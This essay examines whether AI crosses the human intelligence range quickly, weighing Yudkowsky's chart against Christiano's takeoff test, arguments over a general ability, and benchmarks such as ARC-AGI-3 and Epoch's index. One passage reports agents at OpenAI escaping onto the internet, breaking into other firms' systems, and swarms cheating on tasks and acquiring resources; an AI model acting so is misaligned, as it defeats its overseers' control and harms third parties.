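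Scholl separately argued that takeoff hadn't begun, so nobody had yet had much chance to observe whether it would be slow. The argument relied on a test proposed by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff for years. Under that test, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world has never come near.

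One reply was that takeoff had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, with programs speeding up programming and mathematics while still lacking some ordinary abilities. This helps the critics less than it may seem to. Christiano had expected very powerful AI to transform the economy for some years before incredibly powerful AI arrived. If incredibly powerful AI arrives while the economy still looks normal, that would support Yudkowsky's view of takeoff over Christiano's, however long AI spent between the village idiot and Einstein.

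### When the clock started

Seven per cent of 75 years is 5.25 years. Yudkowsky didn't say in his post when that period began, but counting back from the summer of 2025 gives the spring of 2020, about when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. His other remark puts the start in 2024, little more than a year before he wrote, which is less than 2% of AI's history. So he offered two defences with different start dates: that the crossing had taken about five years, which is short compared with 75, or that it had barely started.

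The first of these has already aged. From GPT-3 to December 2026 is six and a half years, about 8.5% of the field's history.

In 2023, someone on the same forum measured progress another way, by placing GPT models on Yudkowsky's chart. They took GPT-2, from 2019, as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as somewhat above a village idiot, and inferred from the chart that AI should match Einstein within about a year. They thought this very unlikely, and asked whether Yudkowsky had made a wrong prediction and whether he had ever acknowledged it.

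In the table, GPT-2 always represents the chimpanzee, and each of four models represents the village idiot in turn. Months are rounded, and the last column runs to 5 December 2026.

| Model taken as the village idiot | Release | Chimpanzee to village idiot | Village idiot to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 16 months | 78 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 49 months | 45 months |
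| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 63 months | 31 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 67 months | 27 months |

The figures in the last column are minimums if AI still hasn't matched Einstein. They are about two weeks too long if the interval should end at the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

If the claim is only that the second step takes less time than the first, whether it holds depends on which model was the village idiot. If it was GPT-3, the claim is false by a wide margin. If it was GPT-4, the claim has not failed yet, but it will if the best people are still ahead in April 2027. If it was o1-preview, the claim cannot fail until 2030. Yudkowsky's late start date therefore matters on this reading, because with GPT-3 as the start the prediction would already have failed.

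The chart suggests a much stronger claim, since it shows the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. The questioner supposed that the step from chimpanzee to village idiot was twenty times as long as the step from village idiot to Einstein. At a steady pace, AI would then have reached Einstein's level ten or eleven weeks after GPT-4, or a little over three months after o1-preview, around New Year 2025. Nobody would say the models of that winter matched Einstein. It makes no difference to this stronger claim which row of the table is right, because even the shortest crossing is 27 months.

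GPT-2 is an imperfect match for the chimpanzee, because it could write paragraphs and had no body to look after. If an earlier program is a better match, the first step is longer and the weaker claim is easier to defend.

Some of those who answered the 2023 question denied, in the year GPT-4 came out, that it was above the village idiot. One said that GPT-4 was far below a village idiot at most of what a village idiot uses a brain for, such as making long plans in a complicated physical environment while steering a floppy body through it. The questioner replied that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees, and couldn't imagine anybody talking to both GPT-4 and a village idiot and concluding that the village idiot was smarter.

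Yudkowsky's dating is hard to check, because he gave no test for it and hedged it with "arguably". o1 was at least a new kind of model for OpenAI, its first reasoning model. GPT-4o was a faster and broader model in the GPT-4 family, and it isn't obvious what new ability would have brought AI to the village idiot's level. The later date also fits awkwardly with his 2023 remark. If GPT-4 was already lingering in near-human space, and AI reached the village idiot only a year or more afterwards, then "near-human" must have meant somewhere below the village idiot. That's possible, but the later date also makes his error smaller, so it deserves more suspicion than his admission of the error.

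One participant in the 2025 discussion proposed a more concrete test, which was whether AI could do a job on its own as well as the worst people in that profession. AI seemed to pass for therapy and tutoring but not for many other professions, even where it was better at most of the individual tasks. The participant thought the claim about village idiots and Einstein might therefore have escaped refutation on a technicality while being wrong in spirit.

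It is also hard to say when takeoff starts. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, avoids this problem by measuring effects. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries and spacecraft would make in one calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work. This doesn't require agreement on which model was the village idiot, but it applies only after the period in dispute.

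### The olympiad bet

The bet Yudkowsky mentioned was with Christiano. In late 2021 they each forecast whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the 2025 event and within the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. They bet for credit rather than money. Because Yudkowsky thought the event about twice as likely as Christiano did, a win for him would give observers one bit of evidence in his favor.

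In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, so Yudkowsky won his bet.

The result indicates that AI was improving at one difficult skill faster than a well-informed advocate of slow takeoff had thought likely. It doesn't show how long AI takes to cross the human range, because measuring that requires a starting point as well as an endpoint. The bet had only an endpoint, and it was well short of Einstein, since olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an hour or two. A forecast of "above 16%" also doesn't imply that the crossing takes weeks, because someone who expected it to take twenty years could have made the same bet.

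Christiano wrote in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, by November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wanted a pause. His view has changed a lot since he took the other side, but the change concerns how fast AI will progress from here, so it doesn't affect the months in the table.

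The participant who recalled the expectations at MIRI reread part of Yudkowsky and Christiano's wider 2021 debate and judged Christiano slightly ahead. Christiano had predicted more investment and revenue before general AI, and smoother progress in programming. Yudkowsky was hard to score because he had mostly declined to make confident predictions, which makes the olympiad bet unusual in his record.

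### The claim since the concession

Yudkowsky has not given up the idea of a fast ascent. He co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a long introduction to the danger from AI that MIRI put on its website in February 2025 and reposted that August. *The Problem* says that systems with "human-level generality" will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. This makes explicit the starting condition that readers of the 2008 chart had to infer.

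Bensinger and colleagues draw their evidence from narrower systems. In board games and in predicting the shapes of proteins, they argue, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. This claim covers only the top of the human range, and they leave out the decades Go programs took to reach it. A defender can consistently hold that AI climbs slowly to the professional level and then quickly surpasses it, but this is no longer the claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence.

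By September 2026 Yudkowsky was describing systems that are hard to place near the village idiot. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back at the year since the book of that name came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents had learned to do software tasks that take a programmer hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos had the hacking ability of a nation state. (So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book.) They say that from May, agents at OpenAI got loose inside the company and reached the internet, and that in July they broke into other companies' systems. Swarms of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, argued among themselves, and chose leaders.

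Systems that plainly act on their own came too late to mark the village idiot level. Yudkowsky's own latest date for that level is o1, almost two years earlier, and a system that can hack like a nation state is already some way above it. A defender might still count from those systems, which would make the time to the Riemann proof about half a year, much closer to what people at MIRI had expected.

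## Arguments for and against a separate general ability

A defender of the argument who denies that language models ever reached the village idiot's level must assume that there is a general ability a system can lack while doing well at a great many tasks. If no such ability exists, a program that matches ordinary people at most things is at their level, and every year it has spent there is evidence against the claim that AI would pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

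One believer in a separate general ability illustrated it with tic-tac-toe. Suppose a man forgets the game completely, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before he plays against a machine that moves at random. The believer expects him to win easily. He would see from the rules that the centre square lies on more lines than any other and plan from there, rather than imagine random moves and note which ones work. On this account, general ability means being able to plan with a new idea before any practice. A critic in the same exchange replied that computers have had the ingredients for this kind of planning for decades but have achieved little with them. In the critic's view, humans surpass other animals because language and culture let them accumulate useful ideas.

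### The imitation argument

Thane Ruthenis, who took part in the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's concession, accepts that language models did not race from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Ruthenis blames the way developers train them:

1. A network starts as random numbers and can do nothing. Within months, training on human text lifts it to writing roughly as people do.
2. The internet holds a vast amount of text by ordinary people. Text that would teach a model to think like the ablest people is scarce, and nobody can get it by downloading more.
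3. Once a model writes roughly like a person, progress therefore slows to a crawl, because each further gain needs new research by humans.
4. So the slow stretch reflects a shortage of data, and the village idiot and Einstein may be as close together as Yudkowsky drew them.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to the third step. He argued that if progress had slowed when imitation ran out, measurements should show a bend at about that point, and he saw none. Time horizons, for instance, had lengthened smoothly up to GPT-4 and, if anything, a little faster afterwards.

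Ruthenis answered that Greenblatt was comparing finished models with one another, when the relevant contrast was between a single training run, which takes a model from nothing to a roughly human level in months, and the years of manual work that follow. In the old scenario of a sudden takeoff, one run would continue through the human range and beyond it. Ruthenis also suggested that a model's progress during training follows an S-shaped curve, but withdrew the suggestion after looking it up. Greenblatt replied that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used, so each tenfold increase yields about the same gain.

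His rule can explain what Ruthenis noticed even if there is no shortage of brilliant authors. A run that lasts 100 days at a constant speed has used 1% of its computing after one day and 10% after ten, so the last ninety days bring only one more tenfold increase. The next tenfold increase needs a run ten times as large, and the developers may have to spend a couple of years building data centres for it. Under the rule, which real runs follow only approximately, a model's ability would therefore rise rapidly at first and then slowly.

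The rule still leaves room for Ruthenis's conclusion, because the gain from a tenfold increase could differ from one kind of AI to another. Greenblatt estimated that for language models it was worth about one standard deviation of human performance, which on an IQ test is 15 points. He could imagine the figure rising to between four and six for a later system, and guessed that a human brain scaled up tenfold would gain about four. He also put two years of AI progress at perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective computing, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If six standard deviations separate the village idiot from Einstein, his figures give these crossing times:

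| Gain from each tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 6 | about 4.6 years |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.5 | about 14 months |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 | about 9 months |

The distance between the two people is the same in every row, so Ruthenis is right that a slow crossing by language models is weak evidence that human minds differ greatly. But the table doesn't show that language models lack a general ability, because a system that had one but gained little from extra computing would cross just as slowly.

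Developers have also moved beyond imitation. In his written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski described how this has raised the limits on what models can do. A model that only imitates can do at most what people have written about extensively. Training on people's ratings of its answers raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often more than they can produce. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it further, because no human needs to know the answer in advance. Ruthenis thought this last kind of training was less general than imitation and wasted more computing power. But models trained this way have since found proofs that no person had written, so a shortage of text by brilliant people explains the limits of models much better for the years before o1 than for the years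 since.

Ruthenis's second defence doesn't depend on data. If a language model's algorithms differ in kind from those in a human brain, regardless of their outputs, then the model's speed through the human range is weak evidence of how fast a truly general AI would cross it. This claim about a separate general ability needs its own evidence.

### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that performance depends on at least intelligence and knowledge, and that a huge amount of knowledge can make up for modest intelligence. A model trained on many worked solutions can often handle a problem by using a method it has already seen, where a person who hadn't seen the method would have to work one out. The participant thought that developers were mostly adding knowledge, which raises performance more slowly than intelligence does. If so, models would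 move slowly through the human range even if only a tiny difference in the brain separates a dull person from a genius.

Testing this requires telling the two ingredients apart. The participant proposed counting how many examples a system needs before it learns something new. People did far better on this measure. A person improves much more from playing a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does.

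A sceptic on the forum gave two reasons why the comparison is weak evidence. First, researchers had hardly tried to make programs learn from few games, because a program can easily play millions against itself. Second, the programs are small. By the sceptic's very rough figures, a game-playing network is about a hundred times smaller than a language model, which is itself ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. Larger networks learn more from each example, so a program a thousand or more times smaller than a brain would learn slowly even if its learning method were just as good.

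Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, an experiment that does try to make language models learn from less text. Researchers train the models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the design and training on the same text more times, they reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen asked whether this just meant that such models do much worse. They do much worse than a child, who gets far more out of the same amount of language than the ability to write shaky paragraphs like GPT-2's. The experiment is still evidence that researchers can narrow the gap with children by working on it.

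Learning from few examples also depends partly on knowledge, so it is an imperfect measure of a separate general ability. A strong chess player can pick up a new opening from a single game because they already know a lot about chess. The participant who proposed the test had a similar doubt, and wondered whether intelligence might simply be knowledge of how to solve problems. If it is, there is no separate general ability for the argument to rely on.

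People also keep learning on the job, whereas developers usually leave a language model's network unchanged after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement over how much this matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfactory solution in 2026.

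Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitation can never give a model the ability to keep learning. He allows that developers might build a system that repeatedly gathers new data and retrains the network, but he argues that the learning would then come from the retraining program, not from imitating people. This is a fair point about imitation, but it matters less when judging the whole system, because a system that keeps learning has the ability regardless of which part does the learning.

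### What produces the performance

Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, challenges people who expect general AI soon to show that a model's abilities have the same sources as humanity's power over the world. He says this power comes from people who figure out how to figure things out, and who use what they learn to build powerful things. He adds that an AI could be dangerous without this, for example if it only designed ways of building things atom by atom.

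Benson-Tilsen argues that a common way of judging people's understanding fails for language models. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, listeners rightly conclude that the person has a feel for the objects involved, and can spot the same structure somewhere new or change one of its properties and see what follows. The same conclusion doesn't follow for language models, he argues, because their developers select them for doing well at tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. Much of what would reveal real understanding takes a long time, is hard to score and has few examples to copy. He concludes that when a model does something impressive, people should partly lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires.

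In the 2025 debate he illustrated the missing ability with a child and a chair. He argued that the child forms the idea of a chair mostly unaided and then attaches the word to it, while a language model gets the idea by copying how people use the word. He thinks a strong mind needs a number of ideas about algorithms that evolution found but researchers mostly haven't. He also rejects the argument that general AI must be close because nobody can name an obstacle. Two years before the debate, he had compared this to expecting a bridge to hold weight just because nothing stops it.

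Demski agreed with much of this. He had expected conversation as fluent as ChatGPT's to come with much more understanding. In his experience, models explained textbook category theory well but made mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. But he did not think the flaw was fundamental. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen. He took this to show a small amount of the disputed ability. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to ideas it already had.

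They also discussed whether models have one large gap or many small ones. A listener compared Demski to someone playing whack-a-mole, because he had an answer to each shortcoming as it appeared but no reason to expect the last one soon. Demski answered that researchers trying to improve AI can miss and try again as often as they like. If he is right about the small gaps, there may be no threshold at which general ability begins.

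Benson-Tilsen's best point is that a model can't learn to discover things by imitating records that omit the process of discovery. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and rarely record the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the hunches that made them drop an idea. Training by trial and reward partly makes up for the missing records, because the model then makes false starts of its own.

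The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets two of his three criteria for real understanding, because it took months and there was no existing proof to copy. It fails the third because proofs are easy to check, and the model also had an expert's guidance. The proof therefore makes it much harder to argue that language models merely rearrange what people wrote, but it doesn't show how well they do on tasks where nobody can check the results.

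Benson-Tilsen's condition suits the village idiot better than a demand for original research does, because every child forms new concepts, and so does the least able adult on Yudkowsky's chart. But he defines the ability by what happens inside a system, which outsiders can't easily observe. A defender can discount any success by supposing that it came from something other than this ability. Unless the defender names something that only the real ability could produce, no result can count against the claim that AI systems lack it.

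### A different kind of AI

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, goes further and describes the AI that he thinks would make the fast crossing. He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have. The AI systems of 2025 could not found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If people were like them, he wrote, angels would have to keep stepping in to hand out tasks and hold the project together.

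His evidence for such a core is the human brain. He regards the cortex, its folded outer layer, as one learning algorithm repeated across about a hundred million similar units, which begin in a random state. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people developed farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified, and those who take up industrial design use the same kind of brain.

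A critic saw no real difference between this and an AI that trains itself for each new job. Byrnes replied that people who expect language models to become general imagine preparing one to run a restaurant by collecting thousands of restaurateurs' emails and files, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human restaurant owner has needed either, and for some jobs the data may not exist.

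From the core he derives a very short crossing:

- Language models got to a useful level cheaply by copying people, and then met a ceiling near existing human knowledge. An AI built around the core would have to work its way up from nothing, so most of the difficulty would come before it did anything impressive.
- Whatever had brought it up to human understanding would then take it further. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it far better than any human took very little more.
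- He guesses that between zero and thirty person-years of research would separate a system that seems irrelevant from one that outthinks people at nearly everything, and that this would take two years at most. The two points might even fall within the same week of a single training run.

His comparison with AlphaZero gives a reason, missing from Yudkowsky's chart, to think that the work wouldn't become much harder between the village idiot and Einstein. His argument doesn't depend on self-improvement either, because he expects the difficulty of improving such an AI, in the terms of Bostrom's formula, to be low throughout the human range, so that ordinary effort would be enough. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI doing AI research, because an AI that was good at such research would already have passed the important point.

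Byrnes considers why nobody has found the core if it is simple and worth a fortune. He answers that useful ideas are sometimes overlooked for years, as wheels on suitcases were. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, might still turn out to have an elegant proof. The proof that arrived seventeen months later is enormous, but formal proofs are always much longer than ordinary ones, so there may still be a short version. A language model helped to find the proof, which is more awkward for Byrnes because he had expected such models to remain research tools in the same class as a search engine.

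Greenblatt's version of the objection about timing was that inventors usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one, so a new kind of AI should go through a stage of being mediocre but useful. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware would go from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one in under two weeks. He also treated the enormous investment in AI as roughly two-to-one evidence for the slower view, which had predicted it. Byrnes had anticipated Greenblatt's first point. He argued that a slow climb requires some obstacle that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he could not think of one.

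Other critics doubted his account of the brain. One relied on Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. Another, who had modelled the deeper parts of the brain, suspected that language models lack an equivalent of those parts. If so, a general AI might be a language model with additions, and the years that language models have spent in the human range would be part of its history.

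Benson-Tilsen only partly agrees with Byrnes. He too thinks language models lack something essential, but he expects it to consist of several hard ideas. He has also warned that one successful example of a program playing against itself doesn't put the full power of that method within reach. AlphaZero learned games with fixed rules and a definite winner, and founding a company has neither. Yudkowsky himself once described human intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts and denied that it expressed a simple principle. The defence of the chart doesn't require general ability to be simple, since language models could also lack a complicated ability, but Byrnes's figure of thirty person-years does require it.

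If he is right, nothing language models do can be evidence for or against his forecast, because it concerns machines that don't exist yet.

### The case against a core

The sceptic who answered the argument about chess games doubts that there is a core of general problem-solving ability separate from particular pieces of knowledge. The sceptic thought that progress in machine learning had added a little evidence against such a core every month for about three years. The sceptic's other arguments are about people.

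When psychologists compare young children with chimpanzees and bonobos, the children stand out mainly in social learning. They understand what others intend, and they copy readily, sometimes including steps that serve no purpose. If this is what sets humans apart, our power over the world comes mostly from accumulated know-how that each generation copies from the last. Language models learn much of that know-how from text, so they would be gaining ability in much the same way as people. A believer in a separate general ability replied that children also replay what they have seen in their minds and draw out ideas that were not obvious in it.

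Training in one field also seldom makes people better in a distant one, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subject, a pattern nicknamed "Nobel disease". This is evidence against a general ability that works immediately on anything. It is much weaker evidence against a general ability to learn, which is what the defenders mean and what Yudkowsky meant in 2008. A chess champion can't diagnose an illness, but might have become a good doctor after ten years of medicine instead of ten years of chess.

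Byrnes's example of deaf children in Nicaragua fits badly with the idea that people mainly copy. The children had grown up without a grammatical language and created one among themselves. Byrnes says a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do that. One reader pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which programs that shared a simulated world, and had never seen human language, began to exchange symbols with recognisable meanings. The experiment shows that learning programs can invent some means of communication without copying it, though a handful of signals is much simpler than a language with grammar.

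These arguments plausibly explain human success without a separate core of general ability, though they don't refute the existence of one. If the explanation is right, the critics' reading of the chart is the natural one. The village idiot and Einstein would differ mostly in what they had learned, and a model partway between them in learning would really be partway between them in ability.

### If intelligence has no single order

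The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel dispute an assumption both sides share, that general intelligence can be measured by a single score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and calls it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. For any formula that combines them into one score, another that is about as reasonable will give a very different result.

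Some invented marks out of 100 show how this affects the chart. The second-to-last column averages the marks equally, and the last column counts mathematics for 20% and the other two skills for 40% each.

| | Mathematics | Seeing what is in a picture | Running a long project | Equal weights | Less weight on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village idiot | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| AI | 95 | 60 | 25 | 60 | 53 |
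| Einstein | 95 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 83 |

The AI has passed the village idiot if the weights are equal, but not if mathematics gets less weight. Einstein stays above the village idiot in both columns because he is at least as good at everything, but his lead shrinks from 35 points to 25. So even when the order of two minds is secure, the scores don't establish how far apart they are.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a single ability behind all the separate ones. If there were, it would settle how much weight to give each. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have a set of more specific aptitudes, and they point out that seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence but has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have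 the wider abilities that may go along with high scores in humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also separate accumulated knowledge from flexible reasoning, as the argument about knowledge does, but they say any way of weighing one against the other would be arbitrary.

They expect AI's abilities to remain uneven, which makes it what they call a strange intelligence, and they think it may never resemble a person overall. They argue that a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it, and that a brilliant result in one field doesn't show that a system has it.

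If there is no separate general ability, general intelligence is a matter of degree along many dimensions. Defenders of the argument then can't start timing AI's progress from the moment it acquires general intelligence, because there is no such moment. Critics can't say that AI reached the village idiot's level in 2023 either, because no such level exists. Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small also fails, since it assumes a single scale. The claim that there is room above human intelligence survives. An AI that did everything better than Einstein would rank above him however the abilities were weighted, and one that did everything worse than the village idiot would rank below the village idiot. The range between those extremes is wide enough to include a pocket calculator and nearly every AI system anyone has built.

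The argument is weaker when a particular purpose determines how much weight each ability gets. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to improve itself can rank systems by how well they do AI research and ignore unrelated skills, such as counting coffee mugs. This gives a single scale again, but a different one from Yudkowsky's. Einstein never programmed a computer, so this scale would place him close to the village idiot unless it also took account of how quickly he could have learned.

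## Tests of single skills, breadth and long tasks

Nobody can yet tell from an AI system's internals whether it has general ability, so the dispute depends on what such systems can do. The oldest tests track how well programs play a single game, while the newest measure how well an AI completes a whole project of the kind that takes a professional days.

### Games and photographs

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) divides the history of computer chess into three periods. Programs reached a human beginner's level almost as soon as they could play at all. They took about 49 years to get from there to playing better than any human, and then improved for about 11 more. (The group's figure of roughly forty years covers a narrower range, from a weak player's rating to the world champion's.)

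The human range in chess is wide on the scale that players themselves use. Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the best human on record, and a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player scores about ten times as much as the weaker one. AI Impacts (2020) also timed other skills:

| Skill | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 49 years |
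| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| Naming what is in a photograph (the ImageNet test) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Draughts took roughly four decades, from Arthur Samuel's programs of the 1950s to Chinook, which won the world title in 1994.

Critics cite chess as evidence against a quick crossing of the human range. Yudkowsky's chart shows a long stretch below the village idiot and a very narrow human range, but chess programs spent no time below the human range and half a century inside it.

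Defenders say the games are too narrow to put a program anywhere near the village idiot. They could add that a chess beginner and a champion differ largely in training. Years of practice can raise a person's rating by hundreds of points without changing the design of their brain. The village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in what they could learn, which chess ratings over time don't measure.

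The photograph test fits a short crossing better, though its three years cover only the step from an untrained person to a trained one. People need training for this test because the categories include many similar breeds of dog. If the starting condition is skill at separate tasks, the crossing has taken from a few years to half a century. Language models' progress in competition mathematics and programming is near the short end of that range.

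### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure breadth. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's results on mental tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and the total is the AGI score.

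| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, because its network doesn't change after training. It can't learn a colleague's name on Monday and know it on Friday unless other software stores the name. The zero lowers its total score by only ten points. A model with the same zero and full marks for everything else would score 90%, which would understate how much it differed from an educated adult. It would resemble a brilliant person with severe amnesia, who might answer any question but would need help to hold down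 a job.

GPT-5 is now well over a year old, so its total is out of date. GPT-4's scores may matter more to the dispute, because it scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which an ordinary person uses whenever something unexpected happens. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, after GPT-4. By the following year, GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for the same skill.

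The human comparison is less helpful. Hendrycks and colleagues set 100% at the level of a well-educated adult, which is far above the village idiot. They give no score for the village idiot, so we can't tell from the totals whether 57% is above or below that level.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that compares definitions of AGI, points out that psychologists fixed the list of abilities before anyone applied it to AI. Developers therefore can't pass by choosing subjects their model is good at. But the list leaves out acting autonomously and doesn't require a system to transfer its knowledge to new conditions. So the ten-ability score is evidence about broad competence but not about autonomous research.

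### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI that can handle unfamiliar problems, released a new test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which consists of small turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), designers made hundreds of these games by hand, and a model playing them gets no instructions, rules or stated goal, so it has to try things, notice what changes, guess what winning would look like and plan how to get there.

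TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop, puts every leading model below 1% at the launch and humans at 100%. Knoop said that the test also did away with the hand-made software that had helped AI win at Go and the video game Dota. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* then rose very fast:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
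|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the jump in September came from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes two setups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. In the other, software from the model's developer also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the score rose to 99.9%. ARC Prize announced that it would report both from then on, so 62.7% is probably the fairer figure to compare with July's. It is still eight times what GPT-5.6 scored less than two months earlier.

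The human standard for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's software, needed fewer moves than this on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

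This result bears directly on the argument about a separate general ability. People learn chess and Go from far less experience than programs do, but GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than the median person to learn the games in this test. It also wrote its own shorthand for each game's rules and used it to plan its moves, much like the man in the tic-tac-toe example.

A sceptic can object that the model has read about many games, and that its developers could have practised on the ones ARC Prize made public. The games are also tidy, in that the same move in the same position always has the same effect and every game has a definite end. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and had warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was one.

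Of these tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the starting condition that the original texts best support, an ordinary person's ability to learn and cope with unfamiliar problems. A defender could use it to date the start of the crossing to the summer of 2026. But its standard is the median person who finished a level, and the village idiot would presumably need more moves or give up, so a model could have passed the village idiot months before it caught up with the median.

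### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

An overall score doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject. Lee broke down an earlier ranking by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. It also led in mathematics, with 170, but in software it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

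The index also has no mark for the village idiot or for Einstein, so it can show that models are improving but not how much of the human range they have covered. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* accepts that a higher score on any such measure usually means a better model, but denies that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability. At some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would change the world, and a better success rate after that would matter much less.

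Epoch also tested the two models at the top of its index on real tasks from its own work. Hong gave the tasks to these two and four other models, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The result counts against the idea that AI matches good professionals at everything. It doesn't settle whether AI matches a village idiot, because Epoch's standard is much higher than that.

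### How long a task AI can finish

A system that needs a person to hand it each small step isn't autonomous, however well it does each step. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, therefore measures the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

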